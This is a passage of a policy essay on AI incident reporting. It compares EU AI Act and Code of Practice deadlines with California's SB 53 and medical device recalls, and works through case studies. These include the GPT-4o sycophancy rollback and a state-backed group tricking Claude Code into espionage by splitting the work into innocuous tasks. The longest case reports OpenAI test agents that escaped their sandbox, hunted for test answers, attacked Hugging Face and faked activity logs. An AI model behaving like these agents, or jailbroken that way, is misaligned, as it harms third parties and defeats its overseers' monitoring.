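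Measure 9.1 of the Code is also meant to help providers learn of serious incidents sooner. Signatories review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of them. They must also tell customers, users and companies that build on the model how to report incidents to the provider or the authorities. The bank with the faulty loan adviser would then know whom to contact, although Measure 9.1 does not require the bank to contact anyone.

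The Code's preamble says that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a signatory learns of an incident, so signatories should keep track of it before anything goes wrong. A provider that deletes its logs after a week may never learn that its model was involved in a death a month earlier, in which case the ten-day reporting period would never start.

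### What the reports contain

The initial report has to cover seven points, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material there is to show the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or intends to do in response
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

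If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it says so in the report. It can submit its root cause analysis later, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It can also wait to report any related pattern from its monitoring of the model. Deferring the root cause analysis largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's worry that short deadlines produce premature analysis, but a company with two days may still struggle to describe the chain of events.

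The last two points on the list make the initial report more useful as a request for help than California's form, which includes neither. For example, a provider could use them to ask the AI Office to warn other companies. The Code does not explicitly require the provider to say whether the harm is still spreading or who else is in danger. If the report gives no end date, an official might be able to infer that the harm is still spreading.

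Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report covering all nine points is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may combine them in one report if it meets the deadline for the first. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

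Suppose a man dies on 1 March. On 10 March, a newspaper reports that he had been following medical advice from an unnamed chatbot. On 12 March, a provider finds the conversation in its logs and suspects that its model contributed to his death. The provider must send its initial report by 22 March. If it does so on that day, updates are due by 19 April and 17 May. If the incident is resolved on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July, five months after the death.

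This timetable is good for learning what went wrong, but much less helpful to the next user who asks the same medical question, who depends on the provider correcting the model in March. The Code says signatories will address serious incidents "as appropriate" and makes named executives responsible for managing the response, but it sets no deadline for stopping the harm. It also doesn't define "resolved", so a provider could consider an incident resolved once it had blocked one kind of request, while an official might want evidence that the model no longer gave similar advice in different words.

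### The Commission's template and companies outside the Code

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Consistent forms make it easier to compare incidents across companies and spot patterns.

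The law firm act legal says one would expect such a template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official handling many reports needs to know which ones describe new emergencies.

To make companies less reluctant to report, the Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code's statement doesn't prevent officials from investigating what a report describes.

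Companies that don't sign the Code still have to report without undue delay. Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". For instance, it could submit its own reporting procedure with different deadlines and explain why they are adequate.

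The Code's deadlines are likely to influence how officials judge companies that haven't signed it. A non-signatory that took 20 days to report a death would have to explain why it needed twice as long as signatories are allowed. But it could argue that its investigation was difficult and that the delay was not "undue". A signatory has less room for that argument because it has promised to report within ten days.

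### What the AI Office can do with a report

The Commission enforces the duties on model providers through the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began a year before the enforcement powers, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. During that year, companies had a legal duty to report, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to.

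After receiving a report, the Commission can use *Article 91* of the AI Act to request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and can set a deadline for the answer. If the information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

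Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to stop a harm. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. Finally, it may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers. This last ground does not mention Article 55, which contains the incident-reporting duty, so the Commission cannot use it to make a provider file a missing report.

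Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting that its provider restrict or recall it. The AI Office can choose to hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider makes in them. On a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall soon after reading an initial report. It would still have to respect the provider's procedural rights and show that the measure was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult while the cause of the incident was uncertain. None of these articles sets a deadline for officials to read a report or act on it.

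The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure, breaks the Act's rules or supplies misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The larger fine gives companies a stronger reason to report, provided officials can discover what they have left out.

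Regulators can learn about problems in several ways. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office about its provider. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a risk. The Act also protects whistleblowers, but in 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter saw gaps in that protection and recommended a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI.

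The Act's confidentiality rules also preserve the authorities' rights and obligations to disseminate warnings, and they let the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where the parties have agreed on confidentiality. A national authority may be harder to reach. In summer 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their single points of contact for the Act.

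Whether anyone acts quickly on a report will depend on staffing. The chairs and vice-chairs praised the AI Office's employees but said there were few of them and that they constantly faced urgent deadlines. The chairs and vice-chairs supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter assuming the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years. More covered models would probably mean more reports for the same officials to read.

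Article 73 contains a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires them to report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and their system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. They must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the duty has little practical effect yet because the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that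 the AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and it will receive the incident reports on those that are high-risk.

### The EU rules compared with SB 53

The table compares California's statute with the Act's duty on model providers and the Code's more detailed commitments.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury or death from unauthorised access to weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
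| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident or, for the fast report, of the imminent danger | Awareness of the model's involvement (Code) |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2, 5, 10 or 15 days (Code) |
| Recipient | OES; for the fast report, an appropriate authority such as the police | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
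| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Seven points at first, including the harm, the response and recommendations to authorities; root cause and related patterns later (Code) |
| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Updates at least every four weeks until resolution; final report within 60 days after it (Code) |
| Power to stop the model | None in SB 53 | The Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a provider that refuses |

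The EU rules cover more kinds of harm and require more information, but California has the shortest deadline. The Code gives a provider ten days to report a death, whether or not other people are still in danger. California's 24-hour deadline applies only if there is continuing danger, so a death with no further threat falls under the 15-day rule, if it must be reported at all.

Suppose a model controlling a factory robot ignores a command to stop and kills a worker. If the developer switches the model off everywhere that evening, it has ten days to report under the Code and 15 under SB 53. If other factories run their own copies and their workers are in imminent danger, California requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Code's limit is still ten days, even though an early warning could protect those workers.

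When nobody is injured, the Code is stricter than SB 53. If a model permanently disables a water company's control system, the Code requires a report within two days. SB 53 would normally require none unless the damage amounted to a catastrophe or the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The Code also requires a report within five days if a model's weights are stolen, even if nobody has yet used them to cause injury. SB 53 would normally not require one.

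The Code's deadlines are outer limits, and Commitment 9 repeats the Act's requirement to report without undue delay. A provider that knows on the first day that other factories are running the same faulty model should therefore not wait until the tenth day to report. Waiting would meet the deadline but may still break the Act. The Commission could fine the provider for the delay, but the fine would come after the days when a warning might have helped.

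## Medical device recalls and model rollbacks

The EU set reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for medical devices before it did so for AI. Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sets these deadlines for products from contact lenses to pacemakers. The table compares them with the deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems in Article 73 of the AI Act.

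| Latest date for the report | Medical devices (Article 87) | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 10 days | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | Death |
| 15 days | Any other serious incident | Any other serious incident |

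The Code of Practice uses the same three numbers for systemic-risk models and adds a limit of five days for cybersecurity breaches. The two articles are also worded alike, since both require a report as soon as the company finds a causal link, or good reason to suspect one, and both treat the number of days as an outer limit. Two of the numbers seem to be older than the Regulation, because *Incident report*, from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, lists limits of 2, 10 and 30 days, apparently for devices that still follow the earlier rules. These similarities don't prove that the AI Act's drafters copied the device rules. The drafters also allowed more time for reporting serious injuries that don't kill, which the provider of an AI system has to report within 15 days and a device maker generally within 10.

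### What device makers must do

Under Article 87, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the usual time, though it may send an incomplete report first. SB 53 and the Code have no such general rule. If the Code had one, a provider that could not tell on the second day whether a blackout was permanent would have to report it and correct the report later.

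The Regulation also covers near misses, because its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious injury. If an infusion pump delivers a drug too fast and a nurse unplugs it before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer still has to report the malfunction. If a chatbot recommended the same overdose and the nurse ignored the advice, the AI Act would not require the chatbot's provider to report anything.

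Manufacturers also get help detecting incidents. EU countries must encourage doctors, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the national authority, which must inform the manufacturer without delay. A manufacturer that considers the incident minor must explain why, and the authority can reject the explanation and demand a full report. A patient's complaint to an authority can therefore start the manufacturer's reporting period. SB 53 doesn't require OES to forward complaints, so a similar complaint to OES about a chatbot may never reach the company that could fix it.

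The manufacturer must report the remedy as well as the incident. The Regulation's term for a remedy is a "field safety corrective action", which can be a recall, a repair, a software change or a warning to users. The manufacturer normally reports the action before taking it, but can act first if the danger is urgent. Article 89 of the Regulation also requires the manufacturer to investigate without delay and assess the risk after reporting a serious incident. SB 53 and the Code don't require a developer to report that it has withdrawn a model for safety reasons unless a reportable incident has also occurred.

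### The Philips recall

In 2021 Philips, a Dutch company, recalled millions of ventilators and machines for treating sleep apnoea. The foam that muffled their motors could crumble into particles that patients might inhale. Philips knew of problems with the foam by late 2015, as American inspectors later found from its correspondence with a supplier. The company disclosed the risk publicly on 26 April 2021 and announced the recall on 14 June. Owners registered their machines by serial number, and Philips began its American repair and replacement programme in September.

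The last steps of this recall were possible because Philips could identify the machines and reach many of their owners. The early steps went badly, and the recall came more than five years after the first known warnings, though seven weeks after the public disclosure. A reporting deadline of 10 or 15 days can't make up for years in which a company doesn't treat complaints as evidence of a dangerous fault.

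Some patients could not safely stop using the product right after the announcement. Philips told people who depended on its ventilators not to change their treatment before talking to a doctor, because stopping could be more dangerous than continuing to use the machine. The recall also did nothing about particles patients had already inhaled.

### Why a recall can keep pace with a faulty device

A medical device is usually a separate object with a serial or batch number, and its maker can find most units through hospitals, distributors and registers. An implant is harder to recover because removing it requires surgery, but doctors can find the patient and monitor the fault.

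The harm also tends to occur one patient at a time. Suppose a company has sold 20,000 faulty infusion pumps, and each week one pump in 10,000 injures someone, which means two injuries a week, or about four in 15 days. If the company takes the full 15 days and then recalls the pumps, it still protects nearly everyone the fault would eventually have hurt.

Suppose a chatbot with 500 million weekly users seriously harms one user in a million each week. The fault is 100 times rarer per user than the pump's, but it harms more than 1,000 people in 15 days. If nobody acts until the report is due, a deadline that is tolerable for the pump is far too long for the chatbot.

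The developer has a large advantage over the pump maker, though, because it can replace a model that runs on its own computers for every user at once, often before a device maker could print recall letters.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI made a correction of this kind in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company gives these dates, except for the progress of the rollback on 29 April, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025):

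- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI begins releasing the update, and finishes the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the company sees that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts returning all users to the previous version, which takes around 24 hours.
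- Tuesday 29 April: free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day.
- Friday 2 May: OpenAI publishes its detailed account of what went wrong.

OpenAI finished the correction about five days after the release began. It had a complete earlier version to return to, and it could use the system prompt as a stopgap without retraining the model. The full rollback still took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

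People noticed the fault quickly because it was easy to see. Anyone who asked ChatGPT about a bad idea and received lavish praise could recognise the problem and post the answer online. A model that inserted rare security flaws into its code might do so for months before anyone connected them to the update that caused them.

OpenAI had some evidence of the fault before the release. Its automated tests looked good and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It believes several changes combined to cause the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. Trial and error corrected the fault quickly, but only after OpenAI had released the update in ChatGPT,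 which 500 million people were using each week, according to the company's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Neither reporting duty was in force in April 2025. If SB 53 had been in force, it would almost certainly not have applied, even assuming GPT-4o was large enough to count as a frontier model. Nobody had accessed the weights without permission, no catastrophe had occurred, and the model had flattered its users but had not deceived its developer about its controls. The law also covers loss of control, which might describe an unintended personality, but only when it causes death or bodily injury.

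The EU rules come closer, because the Code includes serious harm to mental health. OpenAI acknowledges that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. Distress alone probably isn't serious enough. But if OpenAI had learned on the Sunday that the model had contributed to a user's breakdown, a report would have been due by 12 May, or by 7 May for a death. OpenAI completed the rollback more than a week before either date.

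The rollback stopped the updated model from giving more bad advice, but it could not reverse decisions people had already made, such as quitting a job or stopping medicine after ChatGPT praised the plan. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in a device warns the people who have used it. OpenAI explained the fault to the public in two statements, but neither describes any effort to contact the users who had received bad advice. Finding all of them would have been difficult, but the company could have shown a notice in every account used while the updated model was running. The notice might have prompted some people to reconsider advice they hadn't yet acted on.

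### The 2025 espionage campaign

Banning a customer is a narrower correction than a rollback, because the model keeps running for everyone else. Anthropic banned a group of spies in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

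People chose the targets and built the system that directed the attacks. They tricked the Claude model into helping by dividing the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. At the peak of the attacks, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's fuller report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, confirms "a handful of successful intrusions".

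Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out how large the operation was. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detection.

SB 53, which took effect the following January, would not have required a report on the known facts. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury. The deception category doesn't apply because it covers models that deceive their developers, and here the attackers deceived the model. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can count as a catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether four to six human decisions amount to meaningful oversight. This attack wouldn't qualify either way,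 because there is no sign that the damage came near the billion-dollar threshold.

Under the Code, a signatory would probably have had to report the successful intrusions as serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. This depended on which Claude model the attackers used, because in September 2025 the EU duty applied only to models put on the market since 2 August.

Timing matters more here than in the GPT-4o case. Suppose Anthropic detected the activity on 15 September and realised the same day that Claude was taking part in real intrusions. Its first report would have been due five days later, on 20 September, halfway through the investigation and possibly before the company had found every account. A 15-day deadline would have ended on 30 September, after the ten days of bans and notices. If Anthropic took several days to confirm the first intrusion, the five-day period would have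 started later.

An early report could have been useful because Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts but couldn't remove an intruder from a bank's network. The attackers had used Claude to extract private data and create backdoors, which are hidden ways of getting back into a system. After the bans, they still had the stolen data and could use any working backdoor without AI. The victims had to change their passwords, search their systems and close the backdoors themselves, so they needed to know about the attack. Anthropic told affected organisations, although no AI law required it to. A less careful developer could ban the accounts without telling the victims, leaving them exposed.

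### A framework for correcting models after release

Two years before these cases, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, had set out how AI developers could prepare for such failures. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, at a time when, in their view, researchers had paid much more attention to testing models before release than to what a company should do if the tests missed something. They group the possible corrections into five kinds:

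- restricting particular users, for instance by blocking accounts
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering some of its abilities
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down

Anthropic's bans belong to the first kind. OpenAI's rollback shut down one version but restored an older one, which made the shutdown less disruptive. Having many options is useful because a company may hesitate to use the most drastic one. A developer can also keep a list of trusted customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when it cuts off everyone else.

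O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity. A company first decides which events will trigger a correction and who can order it. It then monitors the model, carries out the correction when needed, repairs the model, restores the service and studies what happened. Some corrections can start automatically, which suits failures that develop too quickly for people to discuss. Others need a person's judgement, either because the automatic system has missed the problem or because the correction could do serious damage.

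The paper describes two early shutdowns. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few customers depended on either. The paper warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw models once other businesses have built products on them, and that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives. The Philips ventilator patients were in a similar position. Developers therefore need to arrange substitutes before an emergency and warn customers in their contracts that access may stop.

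The framework doesn't cover open-source models, because the paper considers the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

By November 2026, OpenAI could stop a model much faster than this, at least in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. A job might be a training run or a test in which a model uses software tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November statement on its safeguards from training to release, includes the system.

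According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system uses one model to check another's reasoning and actions, and sends Control Room the number of any job that should be stopped. When that job next requests output, the computers check whether it still has permission and reject the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the computers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again.

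The system covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, not ChatGPT. The company says its public services already have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model. The 35 seconds therefore can't be compared directly with the five days of the GPT-4o rollback. The five days also run from the release of the update, while the 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic monitor has decided to intervene. Restoring the old GPT-4o instantly on that Monday would have saved about one day of the five, because OpenAI had spent most of the time before that discovering the problem.

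Stopping an AI agent can take hours even after an alert. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and employees shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

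According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had already said in August that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. The rule covered training and tests with tools for its more capable models. If it covered this run, the pause came about two hours late.

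A reliable central switch would reduce the delay caused by the failed automatic stop, but not the delay caused by staff wondering whether the alert was real or each assuming that a colleague was dealing with it. For a research job, the safest policy is to halt first and investigate afterwards, because a mistaken halt only wastes some computing time and delays the work. The choice is harder for a model that hospitals or power companies are using, because switching it off by mistake could hurt people.

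If the person who acknowledged the September alert had immediately ordered a halt, and Control Room had been running, the agent would have lost its connection about 16 minutes after its first question. Instead, it stayed connected for more than two hours and 40 minutes. Both times are well within California's 24-hour deadline.

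## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Two months before the September alert, OpenAI had taken weeks rather than minutes to recognise what its agents were doing. In July 2026 the company was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. They ran their own code there, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

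An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Whether the EU's reporting duty applied depends largely on this difference between the models.

### From the first warning to the last shutdown

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for the early warnings as well as the attack:

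- 26 May: Around this date, an OpenAI team notices agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security monitor raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: Responders looking into the failure of an internal service find signs that an intruder has taken administrator control of it. They take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials.
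- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its hacking tests.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again. The next day they break into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal is running.
- 11–13 July: Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
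- 19 July: A monitor alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.
- 20 July: The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.
- 23–29 July: OpenAI shuts down the research model and its close relatives, finding the last version on 29 July.

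Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI's later shutdowns dealt with the danger of a repeat. That danger was real, since OpenAI was still running hacking tests on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of its own cloud systems.

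OpenAI made the link on 20 July, 55 days after the first observation in May. It informed Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The agents that staff saw in May were in training and were not part of the July attack. But OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had this unintended access, and in July that model's agents found new ways to exchange messages and get online. Stopping the behaviour in May might therefore have changed the model as well as closed a gap in the network.

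On 27 June, the on-call staff had to judge whether the agents were attacking only their intended targets, and they decided that the run could continue. Two weeks later, the agents were inside another company's systems. The decision is understandable, because during a hacking test an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working, but it is harder to defend.

Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported one to the maker of the affected software, but within roughly a day the agents were online again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Its engineers had fixed a fault in a service, but nobody had established why a group of agents had looked for it.

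Even the final shutdown was slow for a model that only a few employees used. OpenAI had never released the research model, so it could fully recall it, but took nine days after making the link to find and stop the last version. In an interview with KQED that month, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI contrasted OpenAI's response with that of a food company that withdrew its lettuce while investigators were still checking whether it had caused an outbreak. By 25 July OpenAI had taken a comparable step and stopped all training and use of the research model.

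These dates come mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that their access covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. The account of what staff knew in May, and what they did about it, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

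### When the deadlines would have ended

If both sets of rules covered these events, the reporting deadlines would be five days under the EU Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days under SB 53. California's 24-hour rule would not apply because nobody was in physical danger. The table shows both deadlines counted from each of four dates on which OpenAI learned something important.

| Start of the clock | What OpenAI had learned | End of 5 days | End of 15 days |
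|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | A hacking test had caused suspicious activity inside OpenAI | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | An intruder had taken control of an internal service | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | 25 July | 4 August |

If the periods start on 20 July, both end after the intrusion was over and after OpenAI had told the public, so neither would have made the company act faster. If they start on 5 July, the five-day period ends on 10 July, the day before the agents compromised Hugging Face, and the 15-day period ends a week after the compromise. The report is due either just before the harm or as much as three weeks after it, depending on what counts as discovery.

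The reporting deadline for the attack on Hugging Face most naturally runs from 20 July. The attack began on 11 July, so OpenAI could not have discovered it on 5 July. An earlier date makes sense only if the takeover of the internal service was a separate reportable incident, or if everything from May to July was one incident that OpenAI discovered in stages. Neither SB 53 nor the Code settles where one incident ends and the next begins.

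Under the Code, the takeover on 5 July might have been reportable by itself. The five-day category includes the theft of a company's own model weights, so a company can be both the victim of a breach and the one that reports it. OpenAI also had reason to know that its models were involved, because responders had traced the June activity to agents in a hacking test. It is less clear that the breach was serious. OpenAI rebuilt the service within a day and knew of no damage outside the company, so it could have regarded the event as a test fault that it had caught and corrected.

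Under SB 53, the same takeover would almost certainly not have started the 15-day reporting period. Nobody had been injured, and responders had found an intrusion but had not established that a model had deceived its developer. The case for starting the reporting period on 26 May or 27 June is even weaker under both laws, because by then staff had seen misbehaviour but no serious breach.

All of these are hypothetical clocks. If neither reporting duty applied, no period ran at all, and OpenAI could not have missed a deadline.

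### What a report by 10 July could have changed

A report on Friday 10 July, the last day of the earlier five-day period, would probably not have protected Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from its production systems came at 04:38 UTC the next day, so officials in Brussels would have had only part of a working day to read the report, understand it and call OpenAI. They also could not have ordered OpenAI to act, because the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began only on 2 August.

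The report might have been reassuring. OpenAI could truthfully have written that it had found a breach in an internal service, taken the service offline, closed the gap and restarted its tests, and nothing in that account would have pointed to Hugging Face.

Writing the report might have helped more than sending it, because the Code asks for the chain of events. Someone would have had to connect the takeover with the June alert and perhaps with the messages that staff had seen in May. OpenAI's responders each dealt with the event in front of them, and the leaders who could have kept the tests from restarting did not see the pattern. A formal duty to report can force a company to gather its scattered evidence and show it to someone with the authority to stop the work. Even five days was too long for that, because OpenAI restarted the tests after two days.

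An early trigger also has a drawback, because models often misbehave in tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every breach of a test environment required a report within five days, officials would receive many reports about agents that had done no harm, and a serious incident might be hard to distinguish from the rest. A rule limited to cases where agents take administrator control, or reach the internet against instructions, would produce fewer reports and would still have covered this incident.

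Hugging Face provided more useful information than anything OpenAI had on 10 July. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, but contacted the company only as a worried customer. When the two companies spoke again on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

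An authority with evidence from both companies might have matched it sooner. Under SB 53, it would not have received both companies' evidence, because only the developer has to report.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at California's OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident involving an AI developer.

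The spokesperson's point is less convincing here than it would be for a stolen laptop or an ordinary cyberattack on an AI company, where a narrow law does spare the state many routine reports. In this case, the company's own models attacked someone else without instructions to do so, which is close to the danger that SB 53 was written to address.

OES nevertheless has a strong case under the text of the law. The intrusion was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but the law's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. The damage was also far too small to count as a catastrophe. That left only the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena, writing for LawAI in July, tested the incident against each of its conditions.

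They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available. Nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

The law also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that this exclusion covered the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the law's wording better because the test was designed to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment, not deception of the developer or an attack on a real company. A developer should not escape the duty to report merely because it was running a test.

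They thought the hardest condition to meet was the last, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It did show that models can attack a company on their own, but most progress in AI capabilities also shows this to some degree. They concluded that the state laws arguably did not apply.

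Evidence published since then strengthens the case for reporting. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding is much stronger evidence of deception than anything public in July. It came out in late August, after Snow had told legislators that the threshold was not met. The agency's later statement, as Mission Local reports it, discusses the law's general scope and does not address the logs.

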